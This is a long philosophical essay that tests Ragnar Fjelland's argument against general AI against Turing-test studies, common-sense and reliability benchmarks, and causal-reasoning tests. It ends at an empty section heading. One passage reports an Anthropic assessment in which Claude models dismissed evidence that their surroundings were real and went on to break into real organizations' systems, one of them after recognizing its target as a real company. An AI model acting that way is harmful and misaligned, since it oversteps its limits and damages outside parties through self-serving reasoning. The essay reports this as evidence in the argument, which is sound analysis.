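# How Ragnar Fjelland's case against general AI fares after large language models

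## What Fjelland argued in 2020 and after ChatGPT

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher of science and professor emeritus at the University of Bergen, holds that nobody can build such a machine. In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), he argued that general intelligence requires a body, an upbringing and a part in human life, and that computers have none of these.

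The journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* accepted the paper on 7 May 2020 and published it in June. Between those dates OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large language model. Such a model is a neural network (a web of simple computing units with adjustable connections) that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. As Brown, Mann and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or adjustable values, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They set it a task by writing an instruction or some worked examples and letting it continue the text, without retraining it. In this way it translated, answered trivia questions, did three-digit arithmetic and used an unfamiliar word in a sentence after one definition, though it struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Developers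 usually train newer models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models famous.

So Fjelland committed himself to a number of factual claims about machines only weeks before the evidence began to change.

### Two distinctions

Fjelland contrasts AGI with artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), which engineers build for a specific task or area, and insists that "advances in ANI are not advances in AGI". GPT-3 does not quite fit this distinction, because OpenAI trained it on one narrow task, predicting text, and got a system that could attempt dozens of tasks.

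The other distinction, between weak and strong AI, is older. Weak AI does things that would take intelligence if a person did them, while strong AI literally has a mind and understands. Fjelland puts AGI close to strong AI, because generality is a main feature of human intelligence, but he accepts that AGI may still be weak AI. A machine could therefore qualify as AGI through what it can do, whether or not it understands anything, so its performance can count as evidence.

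### Dreyfus, and knowing more than one can tell

Fjelland revives an argument by the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired as a consultant in 1964. AI researchers at the time mostly built programs from facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus saw this approach as part of a philosophical tradition, running from Plato to Descartes, that treated the body as an obstacle to reason. He preferred Martin Heidegger's view that people have the concept of a hammer or a chair because they grew up in a culture where they handled such things. If much of human knowledge is skill of this kind, nobody can write it all down, and a program made of written rules will lack it.

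Fjelland takes the term "tacit knowledge" for such knowledge from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's best example is riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, which sends the bicycle into a curve that rights it, so riding "straight" is a series of small curves. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts the curvature needed to a quarter. Elementary mechanics gives the same result. A rider who leans at angle θ at speed v stays balanced on a curve of radius r when v²/r = g tan θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the curvature 1/r equals g tan θ / v². Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not improve anyone's riding.

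Polanyi also held that explicit knowledge rests on skill. Physicists cannot learn to run an experiment from a textbook alone; someone with the skill has to show them. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart similarly argued that beginners follow explicit rules while experts no longer rely on them, and that experts who try to state what they do tend to perform worse. Engineers who build a program from experts' explanations will therefore capture less than the experts' full skill.

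Dreyfus thought this proved less than his reputation suggests. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, call his early case an argument by diagnosis. AI researchers had quick successes, promised more and then stalled, and Dreyfus explained this pattern by arguing that the methods behind the successes were unlike the ones people use on harder problems. That is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't prove that AI is impossible. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus granted that a catalogue of AI's failures to date does not show that intelligent machines are impossible. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the later edition of his book, wrote of the kind of AI he had attacked for decades that "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof".

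### From the Go board to the world

Fjelland wants the stronger conclusion that AGI is impossible in principle, but he sees that tacit knowledge alone no longer supports it. A neural network can learn from examples to tell cats from dogs, without anyone listing the criteria. His main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned first from 150,000 games between competent players and then from playing earlier versions of itself. Go experts can often say only that a position has "good shape", yet AlphaGo could evaluate such positions. Fjelland accepts that computers can handle tacit knowledge and that Dreyfus's argument therefore looks obsolete.

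Fjelland responds by distinguishing two worlds. One is the idealized "world of science" of Galileo and Laplace, in which mathematics describes everything. The other is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's lifeworld, the everyday world in which scientists walk about, read instruments and talk to each other, and on which their most abstract theories still depend. Fjelland argues that AlphaGo's tacit knowledge belongs to the idealized world, while Dreyfus had the human world in mind.

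A Go board does fit that description, with its fixed grid and exact rules. But Fjelland gives little support for the general claim that networks are confined to such places. He points out that people select the data, that the data usually relate to some model, and that they consist of numbers. These points apply equally to tasks that computers do well, so they can't be used to predict which tasks computers will fail at. He also describes a network that distinguished huskies from wolves with 90 percent accuracy, but its makers found that it was detecting the snow in the wolf pictures. Relying on the wrong regularity is a real weakness, but it is a different fault from being confined to an ideal world, since snow in photographs is a fact about the ordinary one.

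Fjelland then turns to causes. Where a supposed cause C does not always produce its effect E, he says, the effect should at least be more frequent when the cause is present, or P(E|C) > P(E|not-C). This inequality holds exactly when C and E occur together more often than they would by chance, P(C and E) > P(C) × P(E), and swapping C and E leaves that condition unchanged. So correlation cannot show which of the two is the cause. To find out, someone has to remove the supposed cause and see whether the effect disappears. Fjelland's example is John Snow, the London physician who counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households among customers of one water company and 37 among those of another. Snow then sealed a suspect pump and, in Fjelland's telling, the epidemic ended.

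Fjelland argues that computers cannot handle causality because they cannot intervene in this way. He adopts the "mini-Turing test" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, which a machine passes if it answers causal questions as easily as a three-year-old can. Pearl and Mackenzie say machines fail because they lack a model of reality. Fjelland replies that nobody has such a model, only simplified pictures of parts of reality, and that machines fail because they have no bodies.

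This step has a gap, because people can answer questions about a cause they did not discover. Anyone who reads about Snow can say what would have happened had he closed the pump earlier. Fjelland's own discussion of smoking and lung cancer weakens the step further, because researchers could not wait decades for an experiment and instead compared people who already had cancer with people who did not. He needs the further premise that someone who has never intervened in anything cannot understand reports of other people's interventions.

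The last step is meant to supply something like it. Fjelland says that to understand people is to put oneself in their shoes, which humans can do to some degree because they live in the same world. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested instead that emotions and desires are biochemical algorithms, which computers may come to read better than people do. Fjelland retorts that Harari's sentence would then be a mere product of such algorithms too, and asks how it could be true. This objection is weak, because a pocket calculator's answer is the product of circuitry and is still correct. Fjelland's claim that people understand lives by living one is more plausible, and his conclusion rests mostly on it. He concludes that computers will never reach human-like intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. Taken literally, this condition leaves room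 for a robot that did all three, a case Fjelland does not discuss.

### What would count against him

Three of Fjelland's claims are about what machines can do, and people can test them.

- Machines fail the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and has to tell a machine from a person. Fjelland tried the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku and found it easy to unmask. Judges who did no better than chance, in conversations long enough to probe, would count against him. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, describe a lower bar, which is to fool the questioner 30 percent of the time in five minutes.
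- Machines fail the mini-Turing test, and in Fjelland's view had made no progress on causal questions for decades. The contrary result would be correct answers about unfamiliar stories, including what would have happened had someone acted differently, at least as often as a small child gives them.
- Machines cannot match expert skill outside idealized domains. Here the result to look for is performance equal to that of experts on real cases, with the information as incomplete and untidy as the experts find it.

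The in-principle claim is harder to test. Failures do not establish it, since a later machine may succeed. A single bodiless machine with general intelligence would refute it, but only if we could recognize one. If AGI can be weak AI, broad competence should be enough to show that a machine has general intelligence. Yet Fjelland explains the machines' failures by saying that they are not in the world and "therefore, they have no understanding", and whether a machine understands is a question about strong AI.

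Fjelland argues here that a machine with no place in the world cannot understand, and that a machine without understanding cannot pass the Turing test. If a machine with no place in the world does pass, at least one of these claims is false. A defender of Fjelland can give up the second claim and still deny that the machine understands. That position is respectable, but it abandons the prediction about behaviour, and no test of conversation, causal reasoning or skill will bear on what remains.

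### The 2024 article

After ChatGPT's release, Fjelland returned to the subject in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024), an article in *Cosmos + Taxis*. It discusses a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because nobody can fully model a complex system such as the brain. Fjelland agrees with them about AGI but thinks they are too relaxed about machines without general intelligence. He argues that these can still do harm, partly because people lose skills they stop practising. He worries that students who let a chatbot write for them will not work through the ideas.

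Fjelland writes only a few sentences about ChatGPT itself. He calls its performance impressive and says that its weaknesses are the ones Dreyfus identified fifty years ago. His example, taken from Landgrebe and Smith, is knowing how long to pause in a conversation, which depends on a grasp of the whole situation. He admits that this may be too much to ask of a chatbot, but his deeper reason is that a computer is not in the world, so it cannot in principle distinguish an object from a representation of it, or reality from appearance. He concludes that chatbots will "always remain unreliable".

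That is a prediction, though a loose one, since Fjelland names no error rate or task, and people are unreliable too. He also checks oddly little. He questioned Mitsuku himself in 2020 and printed the exchange, but in 2024 he describes the Turing test again without reporting any test of ChatGPT. He never returns to the mini-Turing test, where he had said computers were stuck.

### A critique of machines that do not learn?

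In the same article, Fjelland quotes an objection from Russell and Norvig, who suggest that Dreyfus could more accurately have called his book *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. In an earlier edition of their textbook, they grant that Dreyfus was right about programs that reason by logic from stated facts and rules, because no set of rules covers every circumstance. They say he had refuted only one way of programming computers.

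Fjelland answered part of this objection in 2020, without naming Russell and Norvig. He discussed learning systems at length, conceded that they can handle tacit knowledge, and based his argument on embodiment and causation instead. This answer gives up the part of Dreyfus's case that Russell and Norvig attack, and the rest depends on the thinly supported contrast between two worlds. In 2024 he answers the objection less fully. He quotes it, then says that Landgrebe and Smith show Dreyfus was basically right. But their argument is about the limits of mathematical models, as Fjelland acknowledges when he calls their approach different. It could be sound without answering Russell and Norvig's objection to Dreyfus's reasons.

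A better reply was available in Dreyfus's own later work, which Fjelland does not cite. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compared learning networks with symbol-manipulating programs in *Daedalus* in 1988, and by 1992 Dreyfus had a case against the networks as well. He described an army project to train a network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well, but then someone noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. The network had generalized from a real difference, the shadows, but not as a person would. Dreyfus thought it would have to share people's common sense to do that. He did not think that learning from rewards, as AlphaGo later did in part, would solve the problem either. A programmer can define success in a game, but in ordinary life people judge how they are doing by their needs and emotions, which may depend on having a vulnerable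 body and a culture.

Russell and Norvig had answers to several of the Dreyfus brothers' complaints, pointing for instance to methods that learn without a human teacher. They were more guarded about background knowledge. The techniques they knew required someone to state that knowledge explicitly, which the brothers denied was possible, and Russell and Norvig called for a serious redesign of neural networks.

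Large language models offer a way around this problem that neither side discussed. They learn from what people with bodies and childhoods have written, without anyone stating the background knowledge as rules or giving the machine a body or a childhood. Martin and Williams see an early version of this approach in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked well for strong players, so it drew on their know-how without any of them having to explain it. Martin and Williams say that Dreyfus's argument did not allow for this and that ChatGPT would have forced him to revise it. They prefer to see ChatGPT as one part of a partnership with the people who write its training texts and prompts, and do not conclude that it is intelligent.

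Fjelland could reply that learning from a record of human life is a poor substitute for living one. But if he means this as a claim about weak AI, not having lived a human life must lead the machines to make observable mistakes.

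## Conversation and common sense

Fjelland tested common sense with a question about a handshake. He took it from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was on the 2008 jury of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test for chatbots. One judge asked a program whose hand the judge would be holding if they shook hands, and the program answered that "we live in eternity". Fjelland put a similar question to Mitsuku, which won the prize five times between 2013 and 2019. Mitsuku answered correctly, then called the question dumb. When Fjelland asked why it was dumb, Mitsuku changed the subject and lost track of the question. He returned to it, and Mitsuku ended by asking "Why do I exist?" Fjelland wrote that any child could have explained why the question was dumb, and he concluded that computers fail because they are not in the world.

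Mitsuku's design explains the exchange equally well. Its maker had written its replies in advance, and the program chose among them by matching patterns in what people typed, so nobody should expect it to defend a remark it had made two lines earlier. GPT-3 was more capable, but Brown and colleagues noticed in 2020 that it had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

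### Three Turing tests

Since then Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run a series of Turing tests. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they invited the public to a website where each judge exchanged messages with one partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person or a machine. They tried 45 combinations of model, settings and instructions about what sort of person to play. Over 4,730 games, judges took real people for human 66 percent of the time, and GPT-4 with its best instructions 49.7 percent of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, was taken for human 22 percent of the time, more often than GPT-3.5 with any instructions.

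In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) repeated the exercise with 500 paid participants, randomly assigned to their roles. Judges now took GPT-4 for human 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent of the time. The title slightly overstates this result. Each judge had only one partner, so a judge who called everyone human would let every machine pass. GPT-4's rate should therefore be compared with the rate for people, which was still 13 points higher.

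The next test closed this loophole. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to Turing's original design, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the person. A judge who guesses at random will be right half the time. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. When the models were instructed to play a particular character, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 percent of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 percent. Without these instructions, they picked GPT-4.5 in 36 percent and the older GPT-4o in 21 percent, about the same as ELIZA's 23 percent.

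Fjelland was wrong about the Turing test, at least in the form he described. He wrote that computers cannot pass it because they are not in the world, but GPT-4.5 passed it and is no more in the world than Mitsuku was.

The judges may not have been testing for understanding. The winning character was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly replied in fewer than five words and did not pretend to know much, which gave judges little to assess. The median game lasted eight messages. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They most often explained their verdicts by the style of the writing, followed by the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen answer that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, since the machine had to seem more human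 than a real person every time. That is true, but the real person was also making small talk for five minutes and had no better chance to show common sense.

The 2025 comparison between students and online workers bears directly on Fjelland's reasons. The students shared a campus with their human partners and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch, which is about as close as a text chat comes to living in the same world. They did somewhat better than the online workers but still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69 percent of games.

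However, judges in Jones and Bergen's 2025 study were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the partner would react, or tried a known trick for making a chatbot drop its instructions. Fjelland did something similar when he asked Mitsuku to justify an insult. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, thinks that some ordinary users are credulous about these models while some experts are not. Jones and Bergen's data give this little support, because judges who said they knew a lot about language models did no better overall, though those judges were not necessarily experts. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert judges and rewards for correct answers. A defender of Fjelland can reasonably ask for these changes before conceding that machines can pass a demanding test as well as an easy one.

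### Ice cubes in a frying pan

Questions written to expose a lack of common sense are a more direct test. SimpleBench is a collection of them, with trick questions and puzzles about space, time and social situations. Its makers report that people with no more than high-school knowledge outscore the best models on it. The test has 213 questions with six possible answers each, according to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI. A model answers every question five times, and its score is the average.

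One public question in SimpleBench's *Try Yourself* goes roughly like this. Beth drops whole ice cubes into a frying pan over four minutes: four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, an unstated number at the start of the third, and none in the fourth. She puts in an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute?

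The right answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions*, is zero, because the ice has probably melted. Arithmetic alone gives a different result. An average of five over four minutes makes 20 cubes, so Beth must have added 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 in the third minute, and the pan would then hold all 20. The options include both 11 and 20. Everybody knows that ice melts in a hot pan, but it is hard to notice that this matters when the question looks so much like a school exercise. Dreyfus thought that programs lacked this sense of what is relevant, and that people get it from their bodies and upbringing.

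Nine people who tried some of the questions averaged 83.7 percent. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, scored 81.9 percent. The difference is about four answers out of 213, and nine people are too few to show that it is real. The standard instructions help a little, since they tell the model that it always picks the most realistic answer, and a model may also have learned what trick questions look like. Neither would lead it to the correct answer, zero, unless it could also connect frying an egg with melting ice, which it can do without any physical experience of cooking.

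### Will chatbots always be unreliable?

Scores in the low eighties also fit Fjelland's prediction, in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, that chatbots will always be unreliable. Some of the best evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which Google researchers looked for easy questions that models get wrong. They wrote 544 prompts, some with pictures, in sets of four closely related questions, and tested 18 models on them. For one prompt, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models are right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average falls to 85.8 percent when they have to be right every time, across repeated tries and related versions of a question.

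Much of this fall is simple arithmetic. A model with a 97 percent chance of getting each of four independent questions right will get all four right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The researchers also chose prompts partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the test doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Still, a calculator that got one simple sum in thirty wrong would be considered unreliable, and the word is a fair description of models in late 2026.

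The word "always" is harder to defend, and so is Fjelland's reason for it, that computers are not in the world. Kelly and colleagues measured the gap between the share of question families that a model gets right at least once and the share it gets right every time. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent. All 18 are language models and none grew up in the world, so not being in the world cannot explain the difference between them. Evidently, most of the inconsistency can be removed without giving a model a human upbringing.

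The kinds of mistakes the models make are more favorable to Fjelland's case. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers concerned what was in a picture, and extra time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Models still do worst on the tasks that come closest to looking at something. This fits the idea that perception takes more than reading, though it may only mean that engineers have more work to do on images.

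Fjelland's reason was that a computer cannot in principle tell reality from appearance. Events in 2026 look like a test of this claim, and Anthropic described them that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told several Claude models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the real internet. The models came across considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, but they mostly disregarded it or explained it away, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

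At first sight, this is what Fjelland predicted. More than once, one model generated the remark that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. Most people would want to know which before going on, and a follower of Dreyfus could say that the difference didn't matter to the machine because it had nothing at stake.

But Fjelland claimed that computers cannot draw the distinction, and the follow-up experiments suggest that they can. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of that model, without the long history of the task, the copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Another model eventually realized that its surroundings were real and stopped, though in most reruns it carried on. A third recognized its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise allowed this. Anthropic calls one of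 the main faults biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. People also reason this way, even though they have bodies. Anthropic found less of this fault in its newest models and reports that more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it, which is hard to explain if the fault comes from not being in the world.

### Can a narrow system solve a new problem?

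Landgrebe and Smith, whose book Fjelland discussed in 2024, argue that ChatGPT is still narrow AI, however many subjects it can discuss, and their argument does not depend on how many errors it makes. In their view, a creature shows intelligence when it responds sensibly to a new situation at once, without trial and error. ChatGPT, they say, can respond only to prompts related to its training material, which is vast but finite, and it merely computes a likely continuation. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, writes that nothing in their argument has changed since ChatGPT appeared. He expects AI to fail forever at tasks that require creativity, and says it will also fail at the tacit side of science.

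The point about likely continuations is weaker than it seems. Rapaport observes that a brain, described at the same level, only fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that it produces meaning. Smith also argues that nobody can collect representative data on human conversation, and that this is why people who get a chatbot on the phone try to reach a human. In the 2025 Turing test, however, judges who were trying to identify the human usually chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person.

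That leaves novelty, for which the best evidence comes from mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the generalized hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

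A proof that nobody had found before cannot have been in the training material. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the training material contained the proof's components, or that the machine found it by trial and error, which their definition of intelligence excludes. Either answer would also disqualify human mathematicians, who learn existing techniques and discard many failed attempts.

Fjelland has a better reply, because mathematics is the purest part of his idealized world of science, a world where he had already granted that computers can do well. Proving a theorem in Lean is a bit like playing Go, since exact rules determine which moves are legal and whether the player has won. On this view, the proofs weaken Landgrebe and Smith's claim about novelty but not Fjelland's contrast between two worlds.

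Holding both defences at once is awkward, though. Smith, following Polanyi, treats the pure mathematician's drive to explore abstract structures as an especially clear case of the personal side of science, which nobody can turn into rules. If mathematical discovery depends on that personal side, machines have either acquired it or found another way to make discoveries. They produced the proofs even if, as a defender can say, they still lack the drive. The reply also doesn't help Fjelland on the Turing test, because small talk belongs to the everyday world on anyone's account.

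### The claim that general AI is already here

Some researchers think language models have settled the question against Fjelland. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, answers yes. It concludes that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

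Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence rather than a single test. They compare these levels to the way we judge intelligence in people. The lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle level requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two levels.

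They answer objections like Fjelland's by saying that many qualities we associate with human thinking are inessential to general intelligence. On this view, a body may be how people become intelligent without being part of what intelligence is. Their view is supported by the example of someone who is almost completely paralysed and talks through a keyboard, but is no less intelligent for it. Fjelland can reply that this person still grew up among other people and still gets hungry and worried. That is a fair description of how people become intelligent, but it does not show that this is the only way to become intelligent.

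Chen and colleagues also complain about skeptics who revise their hypotheses after each new success, always predicting failure just beyond it. The complaint applies to anyone who now replaces the Turing test with a harder one without saying what result would settle the matter. It does not apply to Fjelland's reply about mathematics, because he distinguished between the two worlds in 2020, before any of these proofs existed.

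Part of the dispute is about terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, objects that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because people use the second term for very different things. Smith defines it as the capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can, which rules out a machine that falls short on even one such task. Chen and colleagues require only a wide enough range of achievements.

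Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none did them as well as the institute expects of an employee. That is a failure under Smith's definition, but it may not be under the looser standard, since most people would not do the tasks that well either.

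## Causal questions and the mini-Turing test

Fjelland took his claim that machines cannot answer causal questions from Judea Pearl, who arranges such questions on a three-rung "ladder of causation". The lowest rung, association, concerns how likely y is when x is observed, written P(y|x). The middle rung, intervention, concerns how likely y is if someone makes x happen, written P(y|do(x)). Here "do" means setting x directly, overriding whatever would normally determine it. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns how likely y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead, written P(y_x|x′,y′).

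### The firing squad

Tiehen's *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* quotes Pearl's favourite example, an execution, from Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2018). A court gives an order, a captain signals to two soldiers, A and B, and they fire. They fire only on the signal, they never miss, and one shot kills. Suppose that nothing else will kill the prisoner and that the court orders the execution in half of all cases. How likely is the prisoner to die if A does not fire?

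The answer depends on the rung. Someone who sees that A did not fire can infer that there was no signal and that B did not fire either, so P(death | A does not fire) = 0. If someone instead takes A's rifle away before the court decides, A's failure to fire is not evidence about the order. B will still fire if the order comes, so P(death | do(A does not fire)) = 1/2. Now suppose that A fired and the prisoner is dead. The captain must have signalled, so B fired too, and the probability that the prisoner would have died even if A had refrained is 1.

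Records of past executions would not be enough to work this out. They would show that A and B always fire together, which fits Pearl's story but also fits a squad in which B ignores the captain and fires whenever A does. Disarming A would save the prisoner in that squad but not in Pearl's. More records of the same kind would not reveal which squad it was.

Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose a trial finds that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial results are the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first case and lived without it in the second. Tiehen cites a theorem that the facts on one rung do not, in general, determine the facts on the next.

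Pearl and Mackenzie concluded in 2018 that deep-learning systems with only rung-one data and no causal model "will never be able to answer questions about interventions".

### A missing model or a missing body

Pearl uses "causal model" to mean a set of assumptions about what depends on what. A short program containing the rules of the firing-squad story can answer all three questions. To answer the counterfactual, it infers from A's shot that the captain signalled, replaces the rule for A with "does not fire", and runs the other rules again. Pearl therefore thought engineers could solve the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he expected causal reasoning to give machines human-level intelligence.

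Fjelland rejects this remedy because he thinks only something with a body can handle causes. The short program is a small counterexample. Fjelland could reply that a person had to write its rules. But a child who hears the story also gets the rules from someone else, and presumably has no experience of firing squads.

The two diagnoses also lead to different predictions. If Pearl is right, a machine without a body should do well once it has a causal model or some substitute for one, whereas Fjelland's view implies that it should keep failing.

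### Pearl reconsiders

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, a September interview with Mackenzie (2023), Pearl described giving ChatGPT the firing squad problem. It began with irrelevant remarks about the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it said that the other soldier could still have killed the prisoner. Eventually it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, because either shot was sufficient and soldier 2 would have fired on the same signal. Pearl called this an "A+ answer".

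Pearl said that he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training data made up of text that itself contains causal information. Someone who reads a report of an experiment gets rung-two information without running the experiment, and a novel provides rung-three information when its characters regret what they did. Pearl said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore" for such data.

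He did not conclude that ChatGPT understands causes. In his view, it has no causal model in which to place new knowledge, so a user who moved from the firing squad to a problem about inoculations with the same structure would have to start prompting from scratch. In Causal Bandits Podcast's *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, recorded in spring 2024, he said that language models copy the causal models of the people who wrote their training texts and mix them into a "salad of rumors", though he admitted that he did not know how this mixture works.

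By 2026 Pearl was emphasizing the limits again. According to the summary of *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a January episode of Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, he thinks that current language models do not advance toward AGI and that more data and computing power will not change this. A February social media post, quoted in New Savanna's *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), attributes to him a hospital example in which the language model never receives the raw data on treatments and learns only from what doctors wrote about them.

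This is compatible with what he said in 2023. A model can repeat what doctors have worked out about a treatment without being able to work it out from the figures. But the theorem behind the ladder also applies to people, so a statistician with only a table of observations and no assumptions cannot get past the lowest rung either. Pearl answers that people are born with a template for causal models, which they keep updating. Unlike Fjelland, he expects machines to achieve general intelligence. He told Mackenzie that general AI will eventually become smarter than scientists by choosing its own experiments and revising its theory.

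### Can a machine pass without understanding?

Tiehen, a philosopher at the University of Puget Sound, thinks that some descendant of ChatGPT will pass the mini-Turing test and that this will show a fault in the test. He argues that the word "cause" is as visible as the word "red" to a system that only observes, even if causes themselves are not. A system on the lowest rung can answer counterfactual questions about a firing squad by learning how likely certain counterfactual sentences are in a text about one. It would still depend entirely on people who act and imagine and then write about it. Tiehen describes such a system in Ada Lovelace's words, as having "no pretensions to originate anything".

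The argument works well for stories that resemble what people have already written, but it is less convincing for new ones. To predict the right answer about a situation nobody has described, a system needs some way to track what depends on what, and it is not obvious how that would differ from a causal model. A more informative test would therefore use unfamiliar stories, preferably ones where general knowledge doesn't help.

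Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that researchers were divided about this in 2023. Kıcıman and colleagues were enthusiastic and proposed using language models in place of human experts when setting up a causal analysis. Zečević and colleagues called the models "causal parrots" that repeat causal links from their training texts but cannot reason about causes.

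Vervoort and Nikolaev's own test uses puzzles from philosophy, written with letters in place of real events. In one, C makes D happen, which makes E happen. A would have produced E by another route, but C blocks that route. Most people say C caused E, although E would have happened without C. The chatbots they tried gave the accepted answer in some cases that philosophers still debate. The test used only 25 diagrams, and the puzzles come from a well-known literature, so the result is suggestive at best.

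### From near chance to over 90 percent

CLadder, one of two larger tests central to the debate, consists of yes-or-no questions on all three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. A program generates the questions from causal diagrams and made-up probabilities. In the original study, GPT-4 answered 62 percent correctly, while guessing would give about 50 percent.

Corr2Cause is a harder test. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim must hold in every causal structure consistent with those facts. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) recall in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that seventeen language models did little better than chance. Extra training on such questions raised the scores, but the scores collapsed when the testers renamed the variables, as one would expect from a system that imitates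 text without understanding it.

Yu and Zhou (2026) provide more recent evidence for the parrot view in *Caliper*. They replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with X1 and X2, without changing the numbers or the causal structure. Five small models fell from 61.8 to 54.2 percent on questions about interventions, and nine much larger ones lost 6.7 points on average. The models had evidently been relying on what they knew about subjects such as smoking. But they also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and few people could do these calculations in their heads.

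Models that reason before answering do far better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave two of them Corr2Cause and the steps of a standard algorithm for solving it. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent or become so when others are held fixed. It then identifies any variable that must be an effect of two others. For example, if rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but each is correlated with wet grass, then wet grass is the effect of both.

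The main measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Guessing scores 20 out of 100, and GPT-4 had scored 29. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 with the whole algorithm in one prompt and 84 when the researchers split it into four stages. Part of the gain is due to the instructions, because GPT-4's prompt did not include the algorithm, but following a procedure correctly on unfamiliar cases still takes more than repeating memorized text.

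The algorithm also shows a limit to Fjelland's argument that correlations cannot distinguish cause from effect. The argument holds for two variables on their own, but with three or more, the pattern of correlations can sometimes show which is the cause, provided there are no hidden common causes or unlikely coincidences.

### How a causal test can mislead

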